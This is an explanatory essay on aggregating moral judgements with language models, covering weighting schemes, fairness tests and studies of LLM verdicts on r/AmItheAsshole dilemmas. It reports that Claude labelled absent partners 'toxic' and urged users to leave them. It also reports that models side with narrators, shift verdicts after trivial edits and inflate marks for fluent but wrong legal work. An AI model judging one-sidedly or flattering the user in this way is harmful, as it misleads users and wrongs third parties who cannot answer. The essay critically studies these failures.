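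This conflicts with the non-bias score, which Munir and colleagues base partly on the ideal of an impartial observer. Suppose a worker writes angrily that managers like Dana always punish people who say no. If GPT-5.1 gives the comment 4 for justification, 3 for deliberation and 2 for non-bias, its weight on harm is 14. The same argument made calmly, with a non-bias score of 5, would get 35. A defender of impartiality can say that anger distorts judgement and that not all managers are like Dana. A standpoint theorist can say that the worker is angry because of experience that the calm commenter lacks. Both may be right about the same comment, and raising the score of every subordinate would be no better than lowering the score of every angry one. The worker's experience is evidence about whether Lee could safely refuse, but not about whether he meant to lose the order.

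### Different weights or different experts for each question

The most direct fix is to replace the single weight with a separate weight for each person on each issue. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a way to get these weights when nobody knows how reliable people are. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue and review each other's questions. Everyone then answers some questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed, and their scores become their voting weights on that issue.

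One version of the weight is close to the optimal formula but has a limit. If s is someone's score between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number, the weight is

ln((s + ε) / (1 − s + ε)).

Without ε, a perfect score would give a person infinite weight and make them a dictator. With ε = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 2.40. Manfredi presents the procedure as a proposal and hasn't worked out how well it would resist manipulation. The procedure could test what people know about employment law, but a quiz on whether Lee was wrong would have no agreed answer key.

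A designer could instead assign each question to one expert. Suppose Anna decides whether Lee did harm and Carla decides whether he meant to. The answer happens to be coherent, because Carla agrees with Anna about intent, so the result matches Anna's own view that Lee is to blame. But if Ben decides about harm and Carla about intent, Ben says that Lee did harm, Carla says that he acted intentionally, and the rule blames Lee. A panel of only Ben and Carla would therefore blame him even though both think he is not to blame.

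Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this conflict is general. Under plausible conditions, a group can't give two or more people the right to decide particular questions and also guarantee that it will accept whatever all its members accept. The conflict disappears if the experts' questions are logically unconnected, or if the experts defer to each other. If Ben accepted Carla's view of intent and Carla accepted Ben's view of harm, they would both conclude that Lee was to blame, and the experts' decisions would no longer override a unanimous view. Zagzebski recommends roughly this kind of deference. But Carla's view of harm rests on a moral judgement about what Lee owed Dana, and Hills would say that Carla has good reason not to defer to Ben on that judgement.

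### Choosing a jury, or learning whom to trust

*Jury Learning*, a system that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues presented in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit for tasks where people disagree, such as labelling toxic comments. The user specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members belong to the group that a comment insults. A model trained on individual people's past labels predicts how each juror would vote, and the system reports the jury's decision. When content moderators and other practitioners chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

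For Lee's case, someone could ask for a jury of six shift workers and six managers, and see whether the verdict changes with eight and four. Munir and colleagues object that this method doesn't guarantee logical consistency, though their solver doesn't reconcile one predicate with another either. A more serious worry is that the method only predicts each juror's vote and leaves out deliberation. A real shift worker might notice the colleague's lost shifts and persuade the other jurors that they matter.

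If nobody wants to choose the judges, a program can estimate their reliability from how often they agree. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapt a method from 1979 to groups of language models:

1. Start with a guess about how reliable each model is.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how likely each answer to each question is to be right.
3. Re-estimate each model's reliability from how likely its answers are to be right.
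4. Repeat until the numbers settle.

The test used nine small models and 1,560 questions with known answers, and the answers were withheld from the program. A simple majority vote was right 63.0 percent of the time, and the new method 76.9 percent. Of that gain, 8.4 points came from using each model's full spread of answers instead of only its top choice, and 5.5 came from the weights. Weights based on an answer key did no better, reaching 76.2 percent.

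The method did much better than majority voting on questions where the right answer was in the minority or tied, with 55.5 percent accuracy compared with 6.2 percent, so it can do more than reward conformity. A model that usually agrees with other good models can earn enough weight for its answer to win even when few others share it. But earning that weight takes a long record, which a forum user who comments on one post doesn't have.

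Shared mistakes are still a problem. Rozza and colleagues' models gave the same wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The method's average confidence in its answers was 99.1 percent, but only 76.9 percent of them were correct. If most commenters have never worked under someone like Dana and therefore miss the threat, they will agree with each other, and the program will learn to give their judgments more weight than those of the few who noticed it.

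*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Several language models rated how acceptable each act was, and the program gave more influence to models whose ratings fitted the emerging consensus. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence instead of correctness because such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. That is reasonable for summarizing what the models think, but it means a model counts as reliable when it agrees with the others, and the method goes on to adjust models that diverge too far. Yuan and colleagues try to distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding, which is hard when the consensus is the only standard for comparison.

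### Reporting more than one verdict

Instead of one score, Yuan and colleagues' system gives a separate probability that an act is acceptable under each of five headings: justice, virtue, deontology (an ethics of duties), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. This would also help with Lee's case, because a reader can see when the answer depends on the moral theory.

A program could report disagreement between people in the same way. For the three comments on Lee, it could list that two commenters think he did harm, two think he acted intentionally, and one thinks he was to blame. It could add that Ben and Carla give different reasons for thinking he wasn't. It could also give a conditional verdict, that Lee was wrong to stay away if he could safely have refused the shift, and probably not if he couldn't. The program wouldn't have to rank Anna, Ben and Carla, and readers would see which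 fact to ask about next.

An employer deciding whether to discipline Lee needs a rule for choosing among the verdicts, though a forum doesn't. The employer might decide not to punish anyone whom most of the judges would clear. Lee would then keep his job, even though the votes on both harm and intent go against him.

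## Are the resulting verdicts fair, and to whom?

If an employer uses a program to decide whether to discipline Lee, both Lee and Dana will want to know whether it treats them fairly. A shift worker whose angry comment counted for less than a calm one might want to know too. Their complaints are different, and fixing the program to address one may not address the others.

| Fairness to | What it requires | A test |
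| --- | --- | --- |
| The person judged | Innocent people in one group run no greater risk of blame than those in another | Compare error rates by group |
| The other party | The verdict doesn't depend on who tells the story | Swap the roles and see whether the verdict swaps too |
| The people giving testimony | Equally good evidence gets equal weight, whoever gives it | Rewrite a comment in another dialect, keep its content and compare the weights |
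| People in like cases | Details with no moral importance don't change the verdict | Change the weather or the wording and run the case again |

Overall accuracy can hide unequal errors. Suppose a program judges 100 workers and 100 managers. Half of each group did wrong, and the program is right about 80 people in each. Among the workers, it blames 15 of the 50 innocent people and clears 5 of the 50 guilty ones. Among the managers, it blames 5 innocent people and clears 15 guilty ones. An innocent worker therefore has a 30 percent risk of being blamed, compared with 10 percent for an innocent manager.

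Equal error rates don't remove every complaint of unfairness. Suppose 50 of 100 workers and 20 of 100 managers did wrong, and the program blames 80 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent in both groups. It blames 40 guilty and 10 innocent workers, so 80 percent of the workers it blames deserve it. It also blames 16 guilty and 16 innocent managers, so only half of the managers it blames deserve it. As long as the groups have different rates of wrongdoing and the program sometimes blames innocent people, equal error rates will make a verdict of blame less reliable for the group with less wrongdoing. A designer therefore has to accept either unequal error rates or unequal reliability.

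Both calculations require someone to know who did wrong, which is rare in moral cases. Tests that swap the roles or change irrelevant details avoid this problem, because any sound method should pass them whatever the right answer is. But passing them is not enough, since a program that blamed both people in every quarrel would pass both tests.

### What Munir and colleagues measured

Munir and colleagues evaluated their system on 600 posts that had divided the forum. They started with an archive of more than 30,000 posts and kept those with at least 50 comments. They then scored each post by how evenly its commenters split, with extra weight on disagreement between YTA and NTA. If commenters used only those two labels, the smaller side needed about 32 percent of the comments for the post to qualify.

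The system changed 62 percent of the verdicts (372 posts), mostly from NTA to YTA. The paper calls the forum's verdict the "majority" label, although it comes from the single top-scoring comment. A thread in which most commenters chose YTA can have an NTA comment at the top, so some of the changes may have moved the verdict closer to what most commenters thought. The paper does not report a simple count of commenters' labels, which would show how many changes did so and how much the weights and the solver add beyond that count.

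Reviewers checked the encoding of 400 comments, 20 from each of 20 posts, and accepted GPT-5.1's entries and scores for 81 percent of them. For another 10 percent, they found the justification insufficient. The reviewers judged entries that GPT-5.1 had already filled in, which is an easier test to pass than having people fill in the form independently and comparing the results.

In the last check, reviewers who saw neither the forum's label nor the solver's predicates agreed with the system's verdicts on 43 of 50 posts (86 percent). With so few posts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 74 to 93 percent. The paper mentions three independent reviewers, but its limitations section refers to single reviews per post. If only one person judged each post, nobody knows how often the reviewers would have agreed with each other, so 86 percent could be close to the best any system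 could achieve or well short of it.

The result does favor the system over the forum, at least in these reviewers' judgment. If the system changed 62 percent of the 50 verdicts, as it did in the full set, it changed 31. The reviewers disagreed with the system on only 7 posts, so they would have sided with it on at least 24 of those 31 and agreed with the forum on at most 26 of the 50. This is an estimate, because the paper doesn't give the number of changed verdicts among the 50.

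Agreement with a few reviewers is not evidence of fairness. Munir and colleagues describe it as a consistency check and acknowledge that their reviewers were few and fairly homogeneous. They don't break down any results by group, so a reader can't tell whether the system wrongly blames women more often than men, or misreads comments from some countries more often than from others. Even if they did, the 50 posts would be too few to settle this. With 25 posts in each of two groups, a gap in agreement of up to about 19 percentage points could easily be chance.

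The shift towards blame also does not show that the verdicts became fairer. Munir and colleagues see it as revealing a "stricter, more principled moral ground truth", but a program that blamed every poster would also turn NTA verdicts into YTA. To tell whether the system became more accurate or just harsher, they would need to test it on cases with established facts and count the innocent posters it newly blamed.

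### Does a better argument mean a better judgement?

The system gives well-argued comments more weight, on the assumption that they are more likely to be right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a related assumption in October 2026 by rewarding a language model for arguing well and then checking whether its moral judgement improved. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and the dilemmas that had passed their Z3 filter. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged its own answers by comparing all 28 pairs in both orders, and the training favored the winning answers.

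| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model learned to sound more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and making fewer concessions. It also became less sensitive to the order of the options. But it still sided with the narrator about as often when the roles changed, and it did slightly worse on fables. So a model can do much better on one test of whether it treats like cases alike without becoming any fairer to the other party.

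This is indirect evidence about Munir and colleagues' system, which scores other people's arguments instead of training a model to write them. Forum users don't tailor their arguments to GPT-5.1, although they might start if it determined the verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained only one small model, once for each version of the experiment.

They also found some support for automated quality scores. Before training, the same small model compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. It gave no consistent preference for a third of the pairs. When it chose the same argument regardless of which was shown first, it agreed with human raters 78.5 percent of the time, rising to 93.3 percent where the human preference was strongest. A language model can therefore often identify which argument people consider better, which is useful for ranking arguments, but people can also prefer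 a good argument whose conclusion is wrong.

An older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, showed a more serious weakness when marking expert writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025), three language models each wrote a legal judgment for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the three scripts, with GPT-4o using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

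| Script written by | Substance, committee (of 90) | Substance, GPT-4o | Style and language, committee (of 10) | Style and language, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o marked the style of the two better scripts only slightly more generously than the committee did. Nearly all the inflation was in the marks for substance. GPT-4o gave every script 28 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while the committee gave them all 0. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o mistook fluent legal prose for sound law. The committee also thought the texts looked valid at first, until it read them closely.

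Three scripts, all written by language models, can't show how often GPT-5.1 would make this mistake with forum comments. But GPT-4o gave the scripts 88, 90 and 85 points, while the committee gave them 37, 30 and 8. GPT-4o's narrow range would be a problem in a weighted vote, because if an encoder gives nearly every comment high marks, the weights will barely differ and good arguments will count for little more than bad ones.

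Quality scores could also be too low for people who write in a dialect or a second language. Neither Munir and colleagues' evaluation nor the Polish exam tested this. In a related experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models judging hypothetical defendants from a short text convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard American English. The experiment did not test whether the models would also give those speakers' arguments lower scores.

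Someone could test this directly by having fluent speakers rewrite a few hundred comments in another dialect, without changing the content, and comparing GPT-5.1's scores for the two versions. Even a small penalty would matter, because the system multiplies the scores. A comment with 4 for justification, 4 for deliberation and 5 for non-bias has a weight of 40 on harm and intent. If the rewritten version lost one point on each score, its weight would fall to 24, and it would take two such comments to outweigh the original.

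### The same quarrel, told differently

A fair verdict shouldn't depend on how well Lee tells his story. In March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva published a test of four language models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They compared the models' verdicts on each original post with their verdicts on edited versions of it.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
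| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |

The small edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the original post did, which was about 8 percent of the time. Retelling the story changed them much more often. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and found that all of them kept the original's central conflict, although a retelling can still change how deliberate an act seems. Across all the edits, 58 percent of the changed verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator.

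Verdicts that blamed nobody or everyone were the least stable. After an edit, models changed 54.0 percent of the verdicts that had originally found nobody at fault and 50.6 percent of those that had blamed everyone, but only 8.9 percent of those that had blamed the other party alone.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models blamed him instead. The new sentence is some evidence of his attitude, but it adds no information about what happened.

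The instructions given to the model also affected its verdicts. On unedited posts, asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 percent. When the researchers gave the models a post with no instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Some of that difference may come from the difficulty of inferring a verdict from free-form advice, since two people who tried it chose the same label only 66 percent of the time. Across the different sets of instructions, 1,715 changes cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed, while 395 blamed a narrator whom it had cleared.

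Having several models discuss a case doesn't remove this sensitivity. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, first posted in October 2025, compares two ways of running a debate on 1,000 disputed posts. The models either answer at the same time and then see each other's answers, or take turns. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict on only 3.1 percent of posts, which makes it seem hard to sway. But when they took turns and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately nearly 90 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed in the opening round only about 40 percent of the time. The verdict a person receives could therefore depend on which model answers first.

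Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be steadier. But Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, and changes to the instructions still altered 19.4 percent of those models' verdicts.

Munir and colleagues ask GPT-5.1 to encode comments instead of judging the post, which may make their system less sensitive to the poster's style. They also set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. That makes it more likely to give the same answer to the same input, but doesn't ensure similar answers to slightly different inputs. GPT-5.1 also receives the post and its comments in one prompt, so a comment's score might depend on its neighbors. Rerunning the system with the comments shuffled would test this.

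### Mothers and fathers in a Czech divorce

In an experiment on Czech family law, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026, *Gender Bias in LLMs*) described a divorce to four language models and asked how the parents should divide the care of their children. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. In each run, the researchers gave one parent a problem, such as heavy drinking. They ran every combination 20 times on each model and got 2,494 usable answers.

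The table shows the average share of care that the models gave to the parent with the problem. Parent 1 has Adam's circumstances, and Parent 2 has Eve's.

| Problem | Adam | Parent 1 | Eve | Parent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence towards the other parent | 22% | 25% | 39% | 25% |
| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 43% | 46% | 63% | 59% |
| Regular intravenous drug use | 15% | 19% | 13% | 16% |

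Comparing Adam directly with Eve would be misleading, because Eve also earned less and had taken parental leave. In the Prague case, Eve got 20 points more than Adam, but Parent 2 also got 13 points more than Parent 1, so most of the gap doesn't depend on the names. In the violence case, Eve got 17 points more than Adam, while the unnamed parents got almost equal shares, so the names seem to have made the difference.

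Even this result needs checking. Harašta and colleagues present it as preliminary and report no significance tests, and much of the gap comes from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, it gave a violent Eve 68 percent of the care, compared with 30 percent for a violent Parent 2. It also gave Eve 67 percent when she had repeatedly harmed the children, which is so strange that the script may sometimes have recorded the other parent's share. If it always did so for the violent Eve, her real share would be 32 percent, and her name would have almost no effect in this model. The script did not keep the models' full replies, but the saved ratios might show whether this error occurred.

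A formal system has an advantage in fairness if its rules never use names or gender, because an entry such as harm = 1 then has the same effect for Adam and Eve. But the encoder reads the names before it fills in the entry, and any bias in that reading would affect the verdict without the rules detecting it. A tester could check for this bias by swapping the names and pronouns in a post and its comments, then comparing the predicates.

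### Judging someone who is not there

Dana can't correct Lee's account if she doesn't know he has given it. Munir and colleagues' decision table fails a role swap when two people have hurt each other on purpose, because the blame goes to whoever posts.

People also take such quarrels to chatbots, where there are no other commenters to question the story. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development.

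Severe cases of users handing over moral judgement to Claude were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this were most often about people in the user's life. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and seldom disagreed with the answer. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

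Sharma and colleagues did not test whether these verdicts were right, and some of the partners may well have been abusive. Without the partner's account, neither Claude nor the researchers could find out. User ratings are a poor safeguard because users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average, and the partners, who had the most reason to object, were not there to rate them.

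One remedy is to ask for the other side before judging. If that is impossible or unsafe, as it may be for someone afraid of a partner, the assistant can still give advice that doesn't depend on a verdict, such as how to find a safe place to stay.

### Compared with whom?

A defender of automated verdicts can reply that people are biased too. Munir and colleagues criticize the forum's votes partly because North Americans may end up judging a conflict in Asia, depending on when it was posted. That is plausible, but they do not test whether the votes treat any group worse or whether the system treats that group better.

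Human bias is difficult to measure from court outcomes alone, because nobody can rerun a divorce with the parents' sexes reversed. According to Czech government statistics that Harašta and colleagues cite, courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6 percent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 percent in 2024. The law is neutral between the sexes, but the figures don't show how much of the difference between mothers and fathers came from bias and how much from what the parents had done or asked for.

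A program's biases are easier to find than a judge's, because a tester can give it two versions of a case without the first affecting its verdict on the second. But a biased program that handles thousands of cases makes the same mistake in all of them, while different judges' biases may partly cancel out.

To find out whether a program is fairer than the alternatives, researchers could compare them on the same cases:

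1. Collect quarrels in which both people have given their accounts and someone has checked the main facts.
2. Write several versions of each, changing who tells the story, the names, or the dialect of one comment.
3. Give the versions to the program, to a forum that votes as r/AmItheAsshole does, and to panels of people who hear both sides. Each person sees only one version of a quarrel.
4. For each method, compare how often it blames innocent people in different groups, how often its verdict swaps with the roles, and how often an irrelevant change alters the verdict.

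The same forum comments could also go through a simple count of labels, to show whether the solver's weights make the verdicts any fairer.

This would take far more than 50 posts. If reviewers agreed with the program on 86 percent of cases in one group and 81 percent in another, a study would need about 860 cases per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Panels that hear both sides would be the most expensive part, but an employer deciding whether to discipline Lee could convene one. Even if the program did better than the forum's top comment, that would not show that using it is better than asking Lee and Dana what happened.
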